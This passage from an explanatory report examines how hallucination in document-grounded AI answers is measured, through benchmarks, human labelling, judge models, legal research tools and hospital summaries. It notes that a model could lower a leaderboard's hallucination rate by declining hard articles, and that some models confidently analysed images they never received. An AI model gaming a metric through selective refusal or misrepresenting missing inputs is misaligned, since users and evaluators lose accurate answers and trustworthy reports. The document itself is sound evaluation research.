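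The eligibility rule also treats refusals as errors. The prompt writers made sure that each request could be answered from its document, so a model that declines has failed to address the request. That is fair for these prompts, but the final score doesn't show whether a model invented something, gave a vague reply or declined. The test also doesn't show what a model does when the document lacks the answer.

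Cheng and colleagues introduced the second version in December 2025. It uses the same prompts but has two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a revised grading prompt.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
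| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The best score is lower than in the first version, but the judges changed, so this doesn't mean models got worse. Scores within the table are comparable. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro but was well ahead of it on FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test, so knowing more evidently doesn't make a model better at staying within a document.

o3's low score is harder to interpret. About 64% of its replies failed, but the table gives only one figure per model, so the failures could be mostly unsupported claims or could include many replies that didn't address the request. A long reply with one small addition from memory also fails just as completely as an invented one. Publishing the scores before disqualification and the average number of claims, as the earlier tests did separately, would help to explain the result.

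### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them technical or otherwise complex. Vectara prompts the model to use only the article, keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length, and reply "I am unable to summarize this text" if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

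The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, and it excludes articles the model declined to summarise. A model could therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara points this out and lists each model's answer rate and average summary length next to its hallucination rate.

A copy of the August 2025 table on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, shows why those columns are useful. The table comes from the previous version of the leaderboard, which used about 1,000 easier articles.

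| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

Kimi K2 hallucinated in about 10 articles and left about 105 others unsummarised. If it had attempted those too and hallucinated in one in ten of them, its hallucination rate would have been about 2%, almost double the published figure, which looks close to the other models' rates.

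Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and o3-mini-high have the same hallucination rate, but o3-mini-high's summaries are 29% longer, so it produced one faulty summary for about every 9,900 words, compared with every 7,700 for Gemini. This favours o3-mini-high if the extra words carry information, which average length doesn't measure. The gaps between hallucination rates are tiny. A rate of 0.8% means about eight faulty summaries, so one or two borderline verdicts could change the order at the top of the table.

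The newer, harder articles separated the models more clearly. In Vectara's first results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The ranking of the top 25 included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. This rule is sensible, but it still allowed a model to skip up to 5% of the articles, which is more than the leader's hallucination rate.

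I would be cautious about using these rates to choose a model for questions about a lease. Someone writing a summary can leave out anything unclear, but a tenant who asks about the late fee needs that fact. Vectara also sells the detector that does the grading, and one of its models was in the top five in August 2025.

### Where errors fall in a long answer

Errors tend to be more common near the end of a long answer. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had six models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The summaries could be up to 30% as long as the article. Software split each summary into fifths and scored how well the article supported the claims in each part. For five of the models, the last fifth scored about 5 points lower than the average of the other four fifths. For the sixth, Qwen2.5-7B, the last fifth scored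 about the same as the rest.

When people checked summaries by one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, they found a larger gap, of 7 to 25 points depending on article length. For 8,000-token articles, the score fell from 0.93 in the first fifth to 0.65 in the last. A grader who reads only the first paragraph of each answer could therefore seriously underestimate the hallucination rate.

The cause isn't clear. Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, the model relies more on its own earlier sentences and less on the article. They credit Qwen's steadier results to a setting that limits how much of the preceding text the model can use, because its errors shifted towards the end when they turned the setting off. But the limit was 16,000 tokens, more than enough to cover the longest article and its summary, so the setting shouldn't have made a difference. They also compared Llama's summaries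 of news articles with summaries written by people. The articles' support for the human summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't simply a feature of all summaries.

### Asking for shorter answers

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

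A four-point drop can mean many more false claims in a longer reply, because the reply contains more claims overall. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the word count, a 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many correct claims as a 100-word one, and about 8.6 times as many false ones. An all-or-nothing score would make the longer biography look much worse, while a per-claim score would show only the four-point drop.

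When Zhao and colleagues put false details into the opening sentence, the accuracy of the rest of the biography hardly changed, so early mistakes weren't the main reason for the decline. Accuracy fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several, which suggests that it gave its most reliable facts first and doubtful ones later.

This explanation may not apply when the document contains plenty more to report. A model can write 500 words about a 200-page lease without running out of facts. But if a tenant asks for 500 words on a two-sentence parking clause, the model has to repeat itself, digress or make things up. The requested length should therefore depend on how much relevant information the document contains.

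Shorter answers are not always more accurate. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) trained a model on pairs of its own replies, and one version of the training always preferred the shortest reply. That model made very few claims, and a low proportion of them were correct. GPT-4o could meet a lower word limit by dropping its least certain facts, but training that rewards only brevity does not favor accurate claims over doubtful ones.

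A request for brevity could also cause errors when the question assumes something false. If a tenant asks, "In one word, how much is the pet deposit?", and the lease doesn't have one, a number fits the instruction better than an explanation does. The biography experiment can't show how often this happens, because its questions were about real people and allowed at least 100 words. A tester could measure it by asking the same questions with and without the request to be brief.

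## Human labels and automatic judges

Every hallucination rate depends on a person or a program deciding whether the document supports a reply. Real documents don't come with a database of answers like RIKER's, and a long answer can't be checked against a single value, so testers have human readers or models judge the replies.

### What a reader marks

Suppose a model tells a tenant, "The rent is $1,400 a month, due on the first. You may keep one small dog for a $300 deposit." The lease supports the first sentence but has no rule about pets. Annotators, the people who label replies, could record the error in four ways.

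| Unit | What the annotator decides | Label for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | Whether anything in it lacks support | Hallucinated |
| Sentence | Whether the lease supports each sentence | 1 of 2 unsupported |
| Claim | Whether the lease supports each separate fact | 2 of 4 unsupported |
| Span | Which exact words lack support | "one small dog for a $300 deposit" |

Span labels give the most detail, because a tester can work out the sentence and reply labels from them but not the reverse. But they are harder to agree on, since one annotator may mark only "$300" and another the whole sentence.

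The unit used to count hallucinations can change how models compare. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people marked hallucinated spans in answers from six models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both averaged 0.59 marked spans per 100 words, but 52% of Llama's answers contained at least one, compared with 38% of Mistral's, because Llama's answers were about 70% longer.

### Labels for short passages

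RAGTruth contains 17,790 replies, of which 5,934 answer everyday questions from three retrieved passages. The rest are news summaries and descriptions of businesses. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and earned $25 an hour. They marked hallucinated spans in the replies and gave each span one of four labels.

| Label | Source | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The best ultrasound pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks | The best pictures come at 20 to 32 weeks |
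| Subtle conflict | The restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

Two people labelled each reply independently, and a third reviewed it if their labels differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole replies but only 78.8% of spans. The labellers also noted when an unsupported detail might be true, which applied to 29% of the marked spans in the question-answering task. A tester who doesn't want to count true additions as hallucinations can exclude these spans.

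RAGTruth is less useful for studying refusals. Its prompt gave models a set sentence to use if the passages lacked the answer. That sentence contains nothing to mark, so a needless refusal is labeled the same way as an answer without hallucinations. Later studies often simplify the labels too. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts an answer as hallucinated if it has even one marked span.

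*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) focuses on difficult cases, using passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled 660 summaries by ten models. They labeled a hallucination "unwanted" if it was clearly unsupported and not harmless, and "benign" if it was unsupported but backed by common knowledge or logic, so that a reader would accept it. "Questionable" covers cases where the judgment depends on who makes it. Each summary gets the worst label given to any of its spans.

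Even these specialists often disagreed. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for the clear cases (supported and unwanted), but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class and benign cases counted as supported. The annotators had discussed their differences before these figures were calculated, and when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

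Counting harmless additions also changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. If benign and questionable hallucinations also count, its rate rises to 84% and it falls to a tie for seventh. GPT-4o has the lowest rate when only unwanted hallucinations count, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest when all three kinds do. These rates are high because the passages were hard, so they are a poor guide to how often the models hallucinate in ordinary summaries.

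### Labels for whole books

Both sets use short texts. RAGTruth's contexts average 381 words, and most of FaithBench's passages have fewer than 400. If the source were a book, annotators would need hours just to read it.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided that cost by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. The 26 books, which included recent novels, averaged 121,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. Each annotator checked five machine-written summaries of a book, claim by claim, with the full text open. This took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or $5,200 for all 3,158 claims.

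A second reader labelled 115 of the claims, from two books, and agreed with the first on 91.3%. That sounds better than it is, because most claims were faithful and two careless readers would agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.62 implies that the two would have agreed on about 77% of claims by chance. Their actual agreement was about 62% of the way from that level to 100%.

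A good reader of a book can also recognise that something never happens in it. One annotator rejected a summary's claim that a character named Patricia confronts another named June, because the confrontation never happens. No quotation can prove that an event is missing from a book. When Kim, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo only the passages that annotators had quoted, it was worse at identifying unfaithful claims than when it had the whole book. Half of the unfaithful claims they analysed required indirect reasoning to refute.

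*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to make human labelling more reliable and less laborious, using summaries of stories and medical articles of about 3,000 to 5,000 words. For the stories, replacing one overall rating per summary with a yes-or-no label for each clause cut the typical spread between annotators from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. Labelling a random half of the clauses preserved most of the ranking of summaries (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread grew by 30–40%. Labelling half the clauses suits summaries with many errors, because if an answer has only one invented claim among thirty, checking a random half will miss it half the time.

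Software that highlighted relevant source sentences barely helped annotators. They detected planted errors with 93% accuracy without highlights and 92% with them, and highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of a summary. Nearly all the annotators Krishna and colleagues questioned said they needed to read the whole source first. Highlights were least useful for claims the source didn't support, which are the claims a hallucination test has to catch.

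An annotator who has spent a day reading a 200-page lease can label replies to many questions about it, so asking 100 questions about one lease takes much less annotation time than asking one question about each of 100 leases. But the results may reflect the oddities of that lease.

### Entailment models and judge models

Automatic graders are far cheaper than human labels. An entailment model is trained to estimate whether one text follows from another. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which Vectara developed for its leaderboard, does this kind of job, and its open version has only 110 million parameters. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that receives the document, the reply and a rubric (grading instructions).

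Before the judge grades a summary, FaithJudge gives it worked examples, which are other models' summaries of the same article with the errors that people marked in them. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared FaithJudge with the other methods using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a method catches and the share of clean ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50%.

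| Method | Average over four labelled sets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM, whole summary at once | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| HHEM, claim by claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o with its best rubric | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high with the FACTS rubric | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini-high with labelled examples (FaithJudge) | Not tested | 84.0% |

The FaithBench column puts HHEM and GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because Bao and colleagues used both to find the difficult passages. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy of 84.0% is for clear cases only. It missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. On a similar set, with benign and questionable cases counted as hallucinations, its balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

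The gain from examples was smaller for question answering. On RAGTruth's questions, FaithJudge scored 85.4%, against 81.6% for the same judge without examples. FaithJudge also needs people to have labelled other replies about the same document. That is feasible for a fixed test used to grade many future models, but not for software that checks answers about a lease for which nobody has labelled any replies.

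A judge can also be too strict. With a plain rubric, GPT-4 Turbo caught 90.6% of the hallucinated answers to RAGTruth's questions, but only 33.2% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. A tester who relied on it would report a hallucination rate about 2.7 times the one human annotators found. Niu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Llama-2-13B, on their human labels. It caught fewer of the hallucinated answers (76.3%) but would have overstated the rate by only about a quarter.

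### How the FACTS judges compared with people

FACTS Grounding's scores come entirely from automatic judges. Before launching it, Jacovi and colleagues tested three judges on about 400 replies that people had labelled. The published error rates imply that people had marked 344 of these accurate and 62 inaccurate. This table shows each judge's results with the best of seven prompts.

| Judge | Inaccurate replies passed | Accurate replies rejected | Rejections that people agreed with |
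|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 42% |

When Claude or GPT-4o rejected a reply, people had marked it accurate more than half the time. The figures may slightly overstate how well the judges perform, because Jacovi and colleagues chose the judges' prompts by their results on these same replies.

Gemini and GPT-4o did far better as judges when the prompt asked for a label on every sentence than when it asked for a single verdict on the whole reply. With the single-verdict prompt, Gemini passed 95% of the inaccurate replies and GPT-4o passed 94%. Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem, because GPT-4o still agreed with people on 84.7% of replies, exactly what a program that passed every reply would have scored.

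Mistakes in the two directions partly cancel out in a model's final score, but they also make models look more alike. If *h* is the true share of hallucinated replies, *d* the share of them that the judges catch, and *f* the share of accurate replies they reject, then

reported rate = *hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*

Averaged over the three judges, *d* is 55% and *f* is 11%.

| True hallucination rate | Reported rate |
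|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |

A true gap of 10 points between two models would therefore appear as about 4 points. This assumes the judges make mistakes at the same rate for every model, which may not be true if some models' errors are subtler than others'.

Jacovi and colleagues also tested the eligibility check, which disqualifies replies that dodge the request. They report error rates on 450 replies for a "positive" class, which they don't define but which almost certainly means ineligible replies. The rates imply 150 positive replies, of which Claude misclassified 63%, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. If "positive" meant eligible, all three judges would have rejected at least 26 of the same 150 good replies, or 17%, and disqualification would probably have lowered the leaderboard's scores by much more than the 0.4 to 2.9 points it did.

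On that reading, each judge missed most of the evasive replies. Because the rule disqualifies a reply only when all three judges agree, it can catch at most the 19% that GPT-4o caught. It may also have disqualified some good replies, since GPT-4o alone wrongly flagged 5% of them.

Cheng and colleagues compared the three judges with the second version's replacements, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, on 320 more replies. The precision and recall they report imply that people had marked 252 of these replies accurate and 68 inaccurate.

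| Judge | Inaccurate replies passed | Accurate replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 72% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 71% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 32% | 27% |

The new judges catch many more hallucinations, but they are also stricter with accurate replies. People marked 79% of the replies accurate, while the old judges would have marked 86% accurate on average and the new ones 70%. A model's score could therefore fall by about 16 points between versions even if its replies stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues give no comparable figures for the new eligibility check.

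### Judges that prefer their own replies

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own replies 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Some of that difference could be real, if the judges wrote better replies. Averaging the scores of three judges leaves about a third of the difference, roughly one point, in the score of a model that is also a judge, which is enough to change the order of models with close scores.

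A judge's strictness can matter more. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade one another and themselves on 511 replies each, using labelled examples.

| Model tested | Rate according to o3-mini-high | According to Gemini 2.0 Flash | According to Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| o3-mini-high | 13% | 6% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 22% |

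None of the judges ranked itself first. But the hallucination rate for o3-mini-high more than tripled when the judge was Llama instead of Gemini, so rates from different judges are not comparable, even for the same replies.

### Detecting refusals

A grader also has to recognise when a model has declined to answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing AI applications, describes three methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained on examples of refusals, and asking a judge model.

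Phrase lists are the weakest of these. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, people found 94 refusals among 200 replies. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of them, mostly because the models declined indirectly. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals. A judge trained for the task agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.81). The gap between phrase matching and a classifier was smaller in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of replies and the classifier on 96.3%.

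Most of this evidence concerns refusals of dangerous requests, which are easier to detect than statements that the document lacks an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) measured both and found that automatic labels matched human labels on 95% of replies for safety refusals and 89% for abstentions. The abstention judge sometimes mistook direct answers for abstentions, and it missed some replies that rejected a false premise with a bare "no". A tenant who asks how large the pet deposit is might get such a reply if the lease doesn't require one.

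People also struggle with borderline cases. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% agreement on refusals but only 49% on partial refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues had three people label 300 replies as full, partial or no abstention, then discussed every reply on which the three disagreed. This gave them settled labels that they could use to tune or test their judge.

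Length is an even cruder signal. Vectara's original leaderboard treated any summary of five words or fewer as a refusal. For questions about a lease, that rule would count "$1,400 a month" as a refusal and miss the seven-word refusal specified in Vectara's newer prompt. Graders also differ in how they score refusals. FaithJudge's leaderboard, unlike Vectara's, counts a reply as a hallucination if it fails to summarise the article.

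These mistakes can reverse a comparison. In the invented lease test described earlier, Model A declined 16 of 100 questions and Model B declined 54. Suppose the grader uses a phrase list that misses 41 of every 94 refusals and never flags an answer as a refusal.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that the list misses | 7 | 24 |
| True hallucinations per question | 20% | 6% |
| Reported, if missed refusals count as wrong answers | 27% | 30% |
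| True error rate on attempts | 23.8% | 13.0% |
| Reported, if missed refusals count as supported answers | 22.0% | 8.6% |

The third row shows the result when the grader compares every remaining reply with a reference answer. Model B's rate rises fivefold, so Model B now looks worse than Model A. The last row shows the result when the grader checks only for unsupported claims. A refusal contains none, so it passes as a good answer, and both models look better than they are.

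A judge can also make the opposite mistake and label a fabrication as an abstention, which lowers the measured fabrication rate. If two of Model A's eight fabrications take the form "It doesn't say, but a small dog is probably fine," and the judge labels them as abstentions, the rate drops from 40% to 30%.

### A labelling procedure

This evidence supports grading each reply in three steps, in a fixed order. Before seeing any replies, two annotators read the whole document, decide which questions it answers, and list the facts a full answer needs.

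1. **Does the reply attempt an answer?** The annotator labels it an attempt, an abstention or a non-answer, with blank, cut-off and uncheckably vague replies in the last group. A hedged reply is an attempt if an unsupported answer remains once the words of doubt are gone. This step comes first because a refusal has no claims to check, and later steps would mistake it for a perfect answer or a wrong one. People should review the hedges even if a judge handles the rest.

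2. **Does the document support it?** The annotator splits an attempt into claims, checks each against the whole document, and marks the words that lack support. Separate labels record whether a claim contradicts the document or adds to it, and whether an addition is true or harmless. Readers who disagree about harmless additions can then still use the same data.

3. **Is it complete?** The annotator checks the reply against the list of required facts. A list seems to work better than asking whether a reply addresses the request. In the FACTS image test, which uses lists of essential facts, the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the two possible verdicts, was 72 out of 100. The eligibility judges scored 55 to 61 on their looser question, though on different replies.

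Two people should independently label at least a sample of the answers, and the tester should publish how much they agreed before discussing the labels, corrected for chance.

If a judge model then takes over, the tester has to measure both *d* and *f* on labelled replies and can correct the reported rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

The correction is reliable only if the sample contains enough inaccurate replies. With 62 of them, Claude's miss rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and narrowing that to 5 points would require about 380. A small check, such as the 60-reply audit in the Balzac study, can't supply that many. A random sample of a few hundred replies can't either if the model seldom hallucinates, so the tester needs to label many more or deliberately include replies that are likely to be wrong.

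## Studies of document tools in use

Lawyers and doctors usually use a language model through a product that also searches a database, filters the results and adds citations. Any of those steps can cause a false answer or a missing one, so a model's score on a test like RIKER is weak evidence of how well a product built on it will perform.

### Three legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three tools sold to American lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and AI-Assisted Research (on Westlaw) and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three search for documents and write an answer from what they find. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later select the ones the tools had answered badly. Eighty were general research questions, including bar exam problems. The answers to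 another 70 depended on the place or date, and 30 questions asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

The researchers graded every reply by hand, first for correctness and then for whether its citations supported it. They combined the two labels into three outcomes.

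| Outcome | Replies it covers |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct answers whose citations support the key claims |
| Incomplete | Refusals, irrelevant replies, and correct answers that cite nothing for their key claims |
| Hallucinated | Answers with any false statement, and correct answers whose citations don't support them |

Magesh and colleagues check answers against the law in force, not just the text the search returned. One Lexis+ AI reply took the legal test for abortion cases from a real decision, but that decision was describing a case the Supreme Court has overruled. They count the reply as hallucinated, though a grader who checked only the retrieved text might pass it. They add that checking answers against the supplied text would make more sense for contract analysis, so their hallucination rates don't transfer directly to questions about a lease.

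| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

By the usual headline figure, Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI and hallucinates half as often as the Westlaw tool, which is also from Thomson Reuters. The fifth column, calculated from the rounded figures, shows that the two Thomson Reuters tools were wrong about equally often when they gave a full answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less overall because it gave half as many full answers. This is close to what happened with the invented Model C, which halved its hallucinations by dropping half its answers at random.

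Length explains part of the gap between Lexis+ AI and AI-Assisted Research, because one false statement is enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer with the same number of errors per word, spread at random, about 31% of its full answers would have failed, still well short of the 44% for AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI did no better, even though its answers were the shortest.

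The three outcomes also group different kinds of response together. "Incomplete" covers both refusals and correct answers that lack a citation, though a lawyer could use the latter. A partly correct answer counts as correct. On the false-premise questions, a refusal that mentions finding no relevant sources also counts as correct, which raises the score of a tool that often refuses.

The tools display the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could often work out what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Reasoning errors were involved in 61% of AI-Assisted Research's hallucinations, often when it had retrieved a relevant document. In one case it attributed the defendant's position to the court, which had only described it. Agreeing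 with a user's mistaken premise contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinations.

### The dispute over the tests

The first version of the study, from May 2024, left out AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own guides and checklists, and that its designers meant it to decline questions outside them. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The company then provided access, and the researchers found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated more than Ask Practical Law AI, at 33%, but was also more accurate.

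The objection is fair about the refusals. If the guides don't contain the answer, declining is the right reply for that product, even though the lawyer still has no answer. But the objection doesn't explain why nearly half of the answers the tool did give were hallucinated.

Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests put AI-Assisted Research at about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Two lawyers graded the answers to several hundred real research questions, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose and don't present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. However, they released half of their questions, replies and labels for others to check, and others can't check Thomson Reuters' result from the 90% figure alone.

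LexisNexis objected to Magesh and colleagues' definition of hallucination. The company promises "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues responded with an example. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI replied with a real case by a different judge. They point out that, by the company's standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every reply would never hallucinate. Their definition is more useful here because a lawyer who sees a working link has less reason to suspect the sentence beside it.

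### Legal tests since 2024

These results describe products from the spring of 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they don't cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Newer models haven't necessarily fixed the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

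In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer features from both companies that survey the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets claimants start a business while drawing benefits, and compared the answers with tables compiled by the US Department of Labor. STARA is a research tool that some of these researchers helped develop.

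| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Real provisions it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Westlaw AI reported 596 provisions that weren't in the official tables, against 97 for Lexis+ AI, but Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions that were in them. Lexis+ AI often left a state off its list, and the scoring counts an omitted state as a "no". The figures therefore don't show whether the tool checked an omitted state and found nothing or didn't check it at all.

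The gap between Westlaw AI and STARA is probably exaggerated. The official tables also had omissions, and Afane and colleagues corrected for them only when scoring STARA, which raised its accuracy to 92%. Some of the provisions Westlaw AI seemed to invent may therefore exist. The researchers also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw AI to fit its 300-character limit.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reported missing answers more openly. Lawyers and law librarians graded replies to 200 research questions from ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, without knowing which product wrote each one. Accuracy was 78–81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT. Vals AI also counted unanswered questions by cause. Counsel Stack failed to answer four questions and Midpage three because of technical faults. Midpage and ChatGPT each failed to answer eight for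 lack of sources, and Alexi two.

Refusals were thus rare, and most of the lost accuracy must have come from wrong or partly wrong answers. Some refusals still earned points for their explanations. ChatGPT gained most from this, because it would say it couldn't find a judgment and then answer from memory. Those replies are hedged answers, and because of partial credit, the score doesn't show how many were false. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were absent.

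### Summaries of hospital records

In August 2026 Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on Epic IP Insights, a tool that seven hospitals in one health system used to summarise patients' records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the study covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. The tool summarises records rather than answering questions, so there were no refusals to count.

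Software split the summaries into claims and flagged those it classified as hallucinated. The researchers developed the software on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

The headline "twelve percent of time" is misleading because the figure is a percentage of claims. The detector flagged about seven of the about 60 claims in the average summary. Under the all-or-nothing rule that Magesh and colleagues used, a large majority of the summaries might fail. The hospital tool's 12% is therefore not evidence that it is more reliable than Lexis+ AI at 17%.

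The figure also depends on very little human checking. The detector matched the physicians' judgments on 96.95% of 295 claims and differed on nine. If it differed as often on other claims, the true rate would be between about 9% and 15%, depending on whether its errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Even that range is uncertain, because with only five summaries, one unusual patient could shift it.

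The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. That figure alone doesn't show cherry-picking, as Yesil Science claims, because hospital notes repeat one another so much that a small share could hold most of what matters. But a summary can be faithful to the notes the tool used and still omit an allergy recorded in another note, and a hallucination rate would not count that omission.

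A study of 100 hospital stays, described in Healthcare Innovation's *LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, compared discharge summaries written by models and by physicians. The models' summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but hallucination-type errors were about equally common in both. Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may have been true but not yet in the notes.

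### When the document never arrives

Sometimes a product fails to pass the document to the model. An upload can fail, a scanned file may contain no readable text, or a link may lead to a login page. If the software doesn't report the fault, the model receives a question about "the attached lease" with nothing attached. Every question about the contents is then unanswerable, and the model should say that the file is missing.

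OpenAI tested a version of this by deleting images from prompts that asked about them. Its o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These figures come second-hand from *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that Claude wrote. Both models are now old. The figures cover only prompts with missing images, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was also more likely than o3 to report an image missing when it was there. A missing image may be easier to notice than a missing document, because software can insert a document's text into the prompt with no clear sign of where it should begin.

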